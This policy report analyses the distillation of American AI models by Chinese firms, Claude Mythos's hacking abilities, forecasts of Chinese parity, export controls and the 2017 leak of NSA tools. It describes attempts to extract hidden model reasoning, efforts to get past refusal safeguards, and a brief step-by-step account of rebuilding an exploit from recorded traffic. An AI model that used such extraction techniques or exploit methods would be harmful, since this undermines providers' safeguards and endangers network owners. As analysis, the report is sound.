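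Anthropic has tightened identity checks for students, start-ups and security researchers because distillers had often posed as them, which means more paperwork for genuine applicants too. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a large grey market that exists to get around such checks. Dealers in this market forge identity documents, and some travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass a check in person.

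This market sells access to Claude in China for 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Dealers can afford that partly because they collect free trial credits and split subscriptions among several users. They also sell records of their customers' questions and Claude's answers to model developers. A Chinese company can therefore distil Claude without opening an account. Some of the answers it buys may not be Claude's, though, because some dealers secretly use a cheaper model.

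Companies could catch more distillers by sharing what they find, since one network of accounts may use several American models. The main AI companies have a forum for this, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. In 2014 the government issued a policy statement that removed a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information, and it could do the same here. However, a customer whom one company mistakes for a distiller could then be banned by all of them.

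### Making the answers less useful

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, and a company can hide that reasoning or show only a summary. Distillers then get the answer without the full reasoning, but so do honest customers, who may want to know why the model rewrote a piece of code or recommended a particular treatment.

Hiding a model's reasoning helps only if users can't get the model to write it out. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. The result may differ from the original reasoning and still be good training material. OpenAI found more direct attempts in July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests intended to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI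 model capabilities*. OpenAI traced related activity to more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped all of it by 28 July. It did not say how many attempts had worked.

Independent researchers showed that such attempts could succeed. In early July they recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They told the companies, and the same attacks then stopped working. That is good evidence that the companies closed those holes, but it does not rule out others. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers had moved reasoning traces between OpenAI models.

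A company can also alter its answers. The three agencies recommend subtle changes for suspected distillers, so that their students learn less. The company could leave out intermediate steps, for example, or choose wording that is correct but teaches a student bad habits. But a student can learn from almost any answer a customer would find useful. Large changes spoil the product, and distillers can filter out the worst answers. The agencies note that Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such changes.

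Deliberately weakening answers poses a worse risk to honest users than a ban, because a customer who gets weakened answers may never find out. If the detector in the earlier example were used to select the recipients, more than half of the weakened answers would go to honest accounts. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its output less useful for distillation without affecting legitimate customers, but it gave no figures on how well they worked.

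Model fingerprints are meant to prove copying after it has happened. A company builds a harmless pattern into its model's answers, such as an unusual example when explaining a certain idea, and later checks whether a rival's model produces the same pattern. Suppose the pattern appears in 1 per cent of answers from unrelated models and 5 per cent of answers from the suspect model. In 1,000 answers, that is 50 instances instead of about 10, far too many to be chance. Unlike the watermark in stolen weights, this fingerprint can be checked without access to the rival's model file.

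Honest users would hardly notice a fingerprint, but it doesn't prevent copying. Finding it in another model also may not prove that the developer questioned Claude, because people post Claude's answers all over the internet and the model could have picked it up from web pages. A company could reduce this problem by putting the fingerprint only in answers to accounts it already suspects.

### How much time distillation saves

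Epoch AI tentatively concluded that, for a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute, distillation narrows the gap several-fold but probably doesn't close it. Some Chinese developers are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Epoch admits that the evidence is thin. The student models in the R1 experiment reached their GPQA scores with several times less compute than ordinary training would have taken, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Olmo 3, which was trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only 56 per cent of the time, but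 the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

Distillation could shorten the time a rival needs to catch up. If a piece of training took an American company two months, a rival with a tenth of the compute would need 20 months, or a little under seven if distillation cut the work to a third. The rival can't start collecting the model's answers until the model is on sale, but it can start quickly after that. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

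The example overstates how much work distillation saves because it assumes that every part of the work shrinks equally. Epoch cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the amount of data MiniMax may have collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He also notes that strong reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a distiller still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the computing.

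An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, data and model design. The advisory agrees with the official, but the scale of a campaign proves only that the company thought the data worth having, not how much the data improved its models.

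A better test is how new Chinese models fare after tighter defences cut off the supply of answers. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, they should start to arrive late or disappoint within months. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, was late, but the delay is hard to attribute to those defences because the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres the same month. One source blamed the restrictions for a possible further delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that defences against distillation mainly affect updates to existing models, while the loss of computing power affects the long training runs behind new ones. That fits Epoch's analysis and seems the most plausible reading so far.

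Distillation should help most with narrow skills, and a hacking unit needs only one. But American models refuse many requests about hacking. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found its defences too hard to get past and moved on to the older Opus 4.6. A company that closely guards one dangerous subject may therefore be able to stop distillers from copying that ability, even if it can't protect the rest of the model.

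### The White House memorandum and the proposed penalties

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He conceded that the resulting models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The advisory issued five months later made a stronger claim.

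The memorandum committed the government to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren mocked the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the AI policy institute IAPS, calls for specific penalties and a policy that links distillation to chip access. The link makes sense because a company that has collected 100 billion tokens still needs chips to train on them.

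A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add each one to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could also choose to freeze a company's American assets. Just Security defends that discretion because it leaves the government something to bargain with.

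Just Security's earlier article proposes that the government start with the Entity List, then sanction individual engineers and account dealers, and freeze the companies' assets only if the copying continues. The article recommends these tools over criminal trials because defendants in China would rarely appear in court and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets.

The Entity List alone would probably achieve little. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, yet Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the company in the summer of 2026. Harsher sanctions might work better, but Beijing could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals. In June Reuters reported that the administration had held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions for distillation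 "will be on the table".

### Access through overseas subsidiaries

Some Chinese companies could buy American AI services openly, through foreign subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cited a July 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because American export controls did not cover the use of AI models by such subsidiaries.

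The three leading American companies have different rules. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI excludes China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned customers in places where it thinks it can enforce its rules; in June it suspended users connected with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned subsidiaries wherever they are.

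Anthropic's rule is the strictest, yet Anthropic still reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. A ban on subsidiaries stops legal purchases but not grey-market ones. One argument for selling to subsidiaries is that a named customer with one contract is easier to monitor than thousands of fake accounts, and has something to lose if it breaks the rules. But a subsidiary can also send millions of legitimate-looking requests and pass the answers to its parent, and the seller may find it very hard to tell what happens to the answers after that.

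The US government has also struggled to close this gap with its blacklist. Some listed Chinese companies created unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. A Commerce Department rule would have automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Even with that rule in force, a listed company could get around it by holding only 49 per cent of a new firm, or by buying a model's answers from a dealer.

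## Claude Mythos and the forecasts of when China would match it

A company can also protect a model by keeping it off general sale. In April 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. People soon began to guess how long China would need to build its own version, and most published guesses were between six and twelve months.

### What Mythos Preview could do

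To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which is code or data that takes advantage of it. The worst exploits let the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, an ability called arbitrary code execution.

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds much stronger public evidence for the claim about exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of hacking tests into one index and plotted each model's score against its release date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, so at that pace a model this good would have appeared in about November 2026. The estimate is loose, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about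 three months ahead.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 well-known organisations and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, so the organisations were probably also searching much harder. In the heavily checked code of curl, a program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already good at this work and that Mythos Preview mainly wasted less of people's time on flaws that weren't real or didn't matter.

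The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Neither network has active defenders, so the results apply best to small companies with poor security.

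### Choosing the customers

On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the participants in Project Glasswing, including Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud division, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in April than in the whole of 2025. Palo Alto Networks claimed to have done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, though it credited several advanced models, not only Anthropic's.

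The restriction also made distillation harder, because Chinese developers could not buy the model's answers. It did nothing to protect the weights from theft, and Anthropic could not stop its competitors from selling models with similar abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, mentions four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones by the summer, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Customers get such models with safeguards that the testers had switched off, but the ability had stopped being exclusive within about four months.

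The press also reported that outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. A stolen login does not expose the weights, but every organisation on the list has employees, contractors and passwords that Anthropic does not control. If each of 50 organisations had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 64 per cent.

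In June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June covered these two models and led Anthropic to shut out all users until 1 July.

A rule about who may use a model works only if the seller can tell who the user is. Anthropic could vet a limited number of Glasswing partners one by one, but it could not verify the nationality of every user. The order therefore also took the models away from people using them for defence. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at the Americans for cutting each other off.

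After that the government went back to letting companies choose their own customers. The Atlantic Council thinks this will fail as controls on spyware did. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to restrict spyware exports under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on trade in arms and related technology. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely. QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company, got around Israel's export controls by using a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council wants sellers to identify the real owners of every reseller and business customer. This would catch some front companies but not someone using a borrowed password.

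### What the forecasters predicted

Withholding a model gives defenders time only until a rival has something as good. In April, McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated how long that would be. *China's own Mythos is coming*, his article in the Financial Times, put China's best models about seven months behind the leading American ones, "potentially slightly more". By that estimate, America had seven months to secure its entire digital infrastructure.

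In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Press reports that year also gave a range of six to 12 months. Also in June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI capable of crippling governments and businesses, wherever it came from. "The timeline is not years, it is months", the alliance said, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Officials told Axios that the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency.

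The table counts each forecast from 7 April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached its first users.

| Who | Date | Months | Implied date | What the figure described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | April 2026 | About 7 | November 2026 | China's general lag, applied to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 12 to 24, if America tightens its controls | 2029 or 2030, for models released in 2028 | The general lead that policy could secure |
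| Sacks | June 2026 | 6 to 9 | October 2026 to January 2027 | The American lead in general |
| Press reports | 2026 | 6 to 12 | October 2026 to April 2027 | A Chinese equivalent of Mythos |
| Five Eyes | June 2026 | "Months" | None | Severe cyber threats from advanced AI in general |

Sacks was describing the lead as it stood in June, so dates for Mythos have to be inferred from his estimate. If his six to nine months ran from the day he spoke, they would end between December 2026 and March 2027. The Five Eyes warning is not a forecast about China, although people have used it as one.

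### How testers measure the lag

Analysts usually base estimates like these on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. They find the first American model that did as well as a new Chinese model and count the months between the two release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking into a website. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as the best American models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model released five months earlier.

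On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out a little under seven months earlier. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from this result. In 2025, AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than an American model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at hacking even then, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. The published range describes the best open model on each kind of test, not Chinese models in general.

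Comparisons that aren't limited to hacking give similar figures. Epoch AI has put the lag of open-weight models at about four months, and AISI cites outside data that suggest four to eight.

A lag of this kind measures past progress. GLM-5.2's scores indicate that in June a Chinese company could do what American companies had done in February. Predicting from this lag when China will match Mythos Preview requires assuming that the next step will take as long as the last one. AISI warns against using its figures to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

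Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, which makes McGuire's forecast look early. If American models had kept to the trend, one would have reached this level around November 2026. A rival following the same trend four to seven months behind would reach it between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's full range of three to 13 months widens the window to November 2026 through December 2027, and McGuire's date falls at the start of it.

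This calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories progress steadily. They could instead make a leap of their own, and knowing that someone else has already made one would help them. But the example shows why a general lag of seven months does not mean that China will match Mythos in seven months.

### When the measured lag is wrong

The real gap is larger than the measured one if the tests are too easy. If five of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible because of mistakes in the questions, a model that solves 94 looks almost as good as one that solves 95, even if the second could do far harder work that nobody tested. Epoch AI found that several early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had this problem, and that others used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview. Newer and harder tests showed the difference between the two models.

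Comparing release dates can also understate the gap. An American company may use a model internally for months before selling it, while a Chinese company that needs attention and customers may publish as soon as it can. If the American company had its model for three months before release and the Chinese company released its own immediately, a four-month lag between releases would mean a seven-month lag in development.

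Other errors make the gap look too large. AISI tests publicly available models, and Stamos thought it "quite possible" that China had much better private ones. No public evidence confirms this or rules it out. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

A lower price can partly make up for lower ability. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can retry after every failure may care more about price than success rate, at least when the victim isn't watching.

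The benchmarks also leave out the supply of chips, which limits how many copies of a model a country can run.

### Had China caught up by December 2026?

The first claims of parity came in June, less than three months after Mythos Preview. Security researchers thought GLM-5.2 was on par with it in some bug-finding scenarios but still trailed the American companies in other areas, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Bug-finding was also the skill where Mythos Preview had improved least clearly on earlier models.

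In the same month the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology presented Tulongfeng, a system for finding flaws, as its answer to Mythos. The company's founder had called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China could not let Americans be the only ones to have one. Iasiello reports in OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* that 360 claimed its AI had found more than 3,400 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed over 100 of them.

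Nobody outside China appears to have verified those numbers. Even if they are right, only about 3 per cent of the flaws are confirmed, and a count of flaws depends heavily on how much software a company searches and how much it spends. The count is also a poor measure of whether Tulongfeng can write exploits. 360 sells security products and has a reason to advertise a Chinese Mythos, so its announcement is weak evidence that Tulongfeng matches Mythos.

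In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the first official test of a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, just after its release. They used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, telling each model about a flaw and measuring how far it got towards a complete exploit. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests that K3's reliance on distillation may explain the gap.

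The difference was even greater at the top of the scale, where the best American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and K3 achieved it on none. So in July China's best public model was clearly worse than the leading American ones at the skill that had set Mythos Preview apart.

K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, nine attempts would give it a 61 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as Mythos Preview's chance in a single attempt. But one success in ten is weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Repeated attempts would give a real victim more chances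 to notice, and they don't help with exploits that the model cannot write.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, at first only for trusted partners. The company described it as almost as good at coding and hacking as the best publicly available American models, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further at the end of September, claiming that the model had Mythos-class hacking abilities and weak safeguards.

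If Anthropic was right, China needed only a little over four months, and every forecast in the table was too long. Anthropic knows Mythos better than anyone, and companies don't usually like to announce that a cheaper rival has matched their product. But Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on Chinese AI, and an alarming report about a Chinese model helps that campaign.

The security research company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and was less impressed. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result yet for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Anthropic has published a success rate of 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview on similar attacks that Irregular designed. If the 13 scenarios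 were the same, GLM-5.3's rate was at most 23 per cent, because it never completed the other ten. It may have been much lower, since a scenario counted as completed even if the model succeeded only once in many attempts.

Chinese models did better in two tests published in November. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated corporate networks and found that DeepSeek's model achieved 73 per cent of the goals, against 81 per cent for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's 21. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a Wired article, adds that an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

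The Israeli company A Security tested how well AI models could attack web applications in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. Both models matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security had created the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. But it did not test Mythos, and some of the American models were cheaper ones, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

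At the start of December, nearly eight months after Mythos Preview, Chinese models that anyone can download are close to the American ones at finding flaws and attacking weakly defended networks. But no independent test has shown one of them writing exploits as well as Mythos Preview, and the latest official test of that skill is of a model from July. McGuire's November date looks about right for the easier skills but too early for exploit writing, the hardest one. The time ranges given by Sacks and the press have not yet ended.

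The Five Eyes warning was too vague to be proved wrong, but it has held up reasonably well. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The hackers evidently found the model useful even though it did not match Mythos.

Even a perfect Chinese copy of Mythos Preview would not have closed the gap, because American companies have continued to improve their models. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for a small group of customers. Defenders care both about when China matches Mythos and about when it catches up with the newest American model. Once China has a model as capable as Mythos, any unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit becomes dangerous, however far ahead the newest American model is.

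### Could policy make the lead longer?

Anthropic argued in May that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted quickly. In its view, Chinese companies have talented researchers but far too few chips, and they have stayed close mainly by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. If the government blocked all of this, Chinese companies would not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. McGuire also thinks tighter controls could stretch the lead to 18 months or more.

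The argument about chips has some support. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China if controls become stricter. RAND cited a rate of progress at which the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a country with an elevenfold disadvantage would need about 28 months to make it up, a little more than Anthropic's upper figure.

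The same calculation gives the wrong answer for the present, though. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, which should have put Zhipu more than two years behind. Yet AISI found Zhipu's model only four to seven months behind at hacking. Anthropic would attribute the difference to distillation and evasion of the chip controls. But Chinese companies also have good engineers and read published research, which export rules would not change. The more these explain the short lag, the less Anthropic's policies would lengthen it.

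Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the measures it proposes. Stricter chip controls and a law that makes unauthorised distillation clearly illegal would hurt companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and government support for exports of American AI would help Anthropic sell it. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and McGuire reached a similar figure without that interest. But neither shows how the figure of 12 to 24 months follows from the proposed measures, so it is better read as an aim than as an estimate.

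It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic claims a large one would give democracies room to set rules and make Beijing more willing to discuss safety. When Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead America needed to be, none of them had a clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, while commentators have described China as catching up throughout. If no lead ever feels safe, a larger one may not bring about the caution its supporters promise.

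### Beijing's own controls

China is also considering how to protect its own models. In July, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that they also considered using national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. Chinese officials had worried about what Mythos could do to their country's networks, so they were reacting to much the same fear as the Americans.

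On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ban would cover tools that generate malicious code, and the licence requirement would cover tools that find flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Exporters have had to register any transfer of these technologies since the day of the announcement, even though the list was a draft.

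Companies would also need a licence to export the weights and core methods of their largest models. A model would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. No released Chinese model is thought to have passed this mark, and the largest training runs have used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk lists four such models, including Kimi K3.
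- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The last condition could catch almost any successful model, because different rankings have different top tens. Developers could easily avoid the second by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. Models whose weights are already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish weights quickly, before the rules take effect, which is the opposite of what a government worried about misuse would want.

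A ministry spokesperson gave safety as the reason, saying malicious groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, thinks Beijing has another motive, as it increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. Both can be true, since a state that wants to keep a hacking model from foreign criminals may also want it for its own use.

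Chinese companies have already changed what they release. In November the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were weaker at attack and better at defence. Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model, so users cannot download the full version. After reviewing GLM-5.3's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems, Zhipu had still published the model's weights, which nobody can now take back.

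Xiaojian Li of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI says leaving hacking material out of a model's training is effective but not a complete solution. Leaving it out makes a downloaded model less useful to a criminal who can't train it further, but a state could do that training. The Chinese state may not need to, because the draft rules control exports, and a company could publish a weakened version while supplying the full one to a Chinese hacking unit.

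This will make the lag harder to measure. Most of what foreign testers know about Chinese hacking models comes from versions that the companies made public. If those versions are now deliberately weaker, the measured gap could widen in 2027 while the real one shrinks.

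## How fast states used the leaked NSA hacking tools

Forecasts of when China will match Mythos do not cover how long a state takes to use a capability once it has it. The evidence with the clearest dates comes from 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the NSA had kept secret. American prosecutors say that North Korean hackers used one of them in a worldwide attack 28 days later. Another attack, which the American and British governments blame on the Russian military, came 74 days after the leak.

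The best known of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network, letting an attacker run programs on someone else's computer without a password. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post report. Early versions crashed so many computers that the tool got the nickname EternalBlueScreen, and a senior supervisor had to approve every target. The NSA later made it more stable, so whoever picked up the leaked version didn't have to do that work themselves.

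### From publication to attack

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, offering the NSA's tools at auction. By January 2017 they had published a list of what they held, according to Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017). After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March (Microsoft, *MS17-010*, 2017).

CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) dates the publication of the tools to 14 April. An FBI affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice gives 15 April, which would shorten every interval measured from publication by a day.

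| Date in 2017 | Event | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the repair | 31 before |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 0 |
| 21 April | Researchers report a leaked backdoor on tens of thousands of computers | 7 |
| 23 April | Someone at a North Korean internet address reads research on the exploit | 9 |
| 9 May | A security company publishes reusable code for the exploit | 25 |
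| 12 May | WannaCry | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 74 |

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Its makers had used two earlier versions, one in February and another in March and April. Those versions used stolen logins to spread, could do so only inside a network the hackers had already broken into, and hit few victims. The May version was nearly identical except that it used the leaked exploit to spread by itself. The hackers therefore had a working weapon before the leak and lacked only a good way to spread it.

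The hackers probably had unintended help from security researchers. An analyst at RiskSense, an American security company, wrote about the exploit on his blog on 18 and 21 April. According to the affidavit, someone at a North Korean internet address visited the blog on 23 and 26 April and again on 10, 11 and 12 May. On 9 May, RiskSense released its own version of the code so that security testers could check their customers' computers. The defence company BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry probably contained part of this version. If so, the hackers went from RiskSense's code to the attack in three days, and may have spent much of the previous 25 days waiting for someone else to make the exploit easier to reuse.

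WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which cancelled 6,912 appointments in a week. It failed as a way of making money. By early August about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000 in total, and the program could not automatically match a payment to the key that would unlock the victim's files. Perhaps the hackers were in a hurry. A state willing to accept such a crude result can skip most of the testing that slows other users down.

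In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes him as a member of a government-sponsored team.

NotPetya, which came six weeks after WannaCry, also used leaked NSA tools, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). The security company ESET estimated that about 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. The White House blamed the Russian military, as did the British government, according to the German broadcaster DW. Russia denied it. In 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges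 against six Russian military intelligence officers in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*. No court has tested these charges or those against Park.

Russia may have taken 74 days because it was waiting for a good moment to attack a particular enemy, not because it needed longer than North Korea to master the tools. States may also have used the tools earlier in less visible ways. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* says researchers were finding DoublePulsar, one of the leaked backdoors, on tens of thousands of computers a week after the leak. Nobody has shown that a state put it there, but someone could evidently run the tools within days.

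The intervals could also understate how long a state had to prepare. The Shadow Brokers had at least some of the tools eight months before the April release. If a state was behind the group, or had bought from it, that state had far more than 74 days.

### Chinese groups had some of the tools earlier

Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a hacking group that used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, 379 days before the Shadow Brokers published their version. An hour later, the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec does not name a country behind the group, but other researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

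Buckeye's copy seems not to have come from the Shadow Brokers' collection, because it worked on newer versions of Windows than the leaked copy did. The group also never used the NSA's software for managing the tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from a recording of an NSA attack.

1. The NSA's exploit sends specially constructed messages to a computer. The victim, or anyone else monitoring the network, records them.
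2. Analysts send the recorded messages to a test computer to find out which ones trigger the flaw.
3. They write a program that sends similar messages to a target of their own.
4. They replace whatever the recording doesn't contain.

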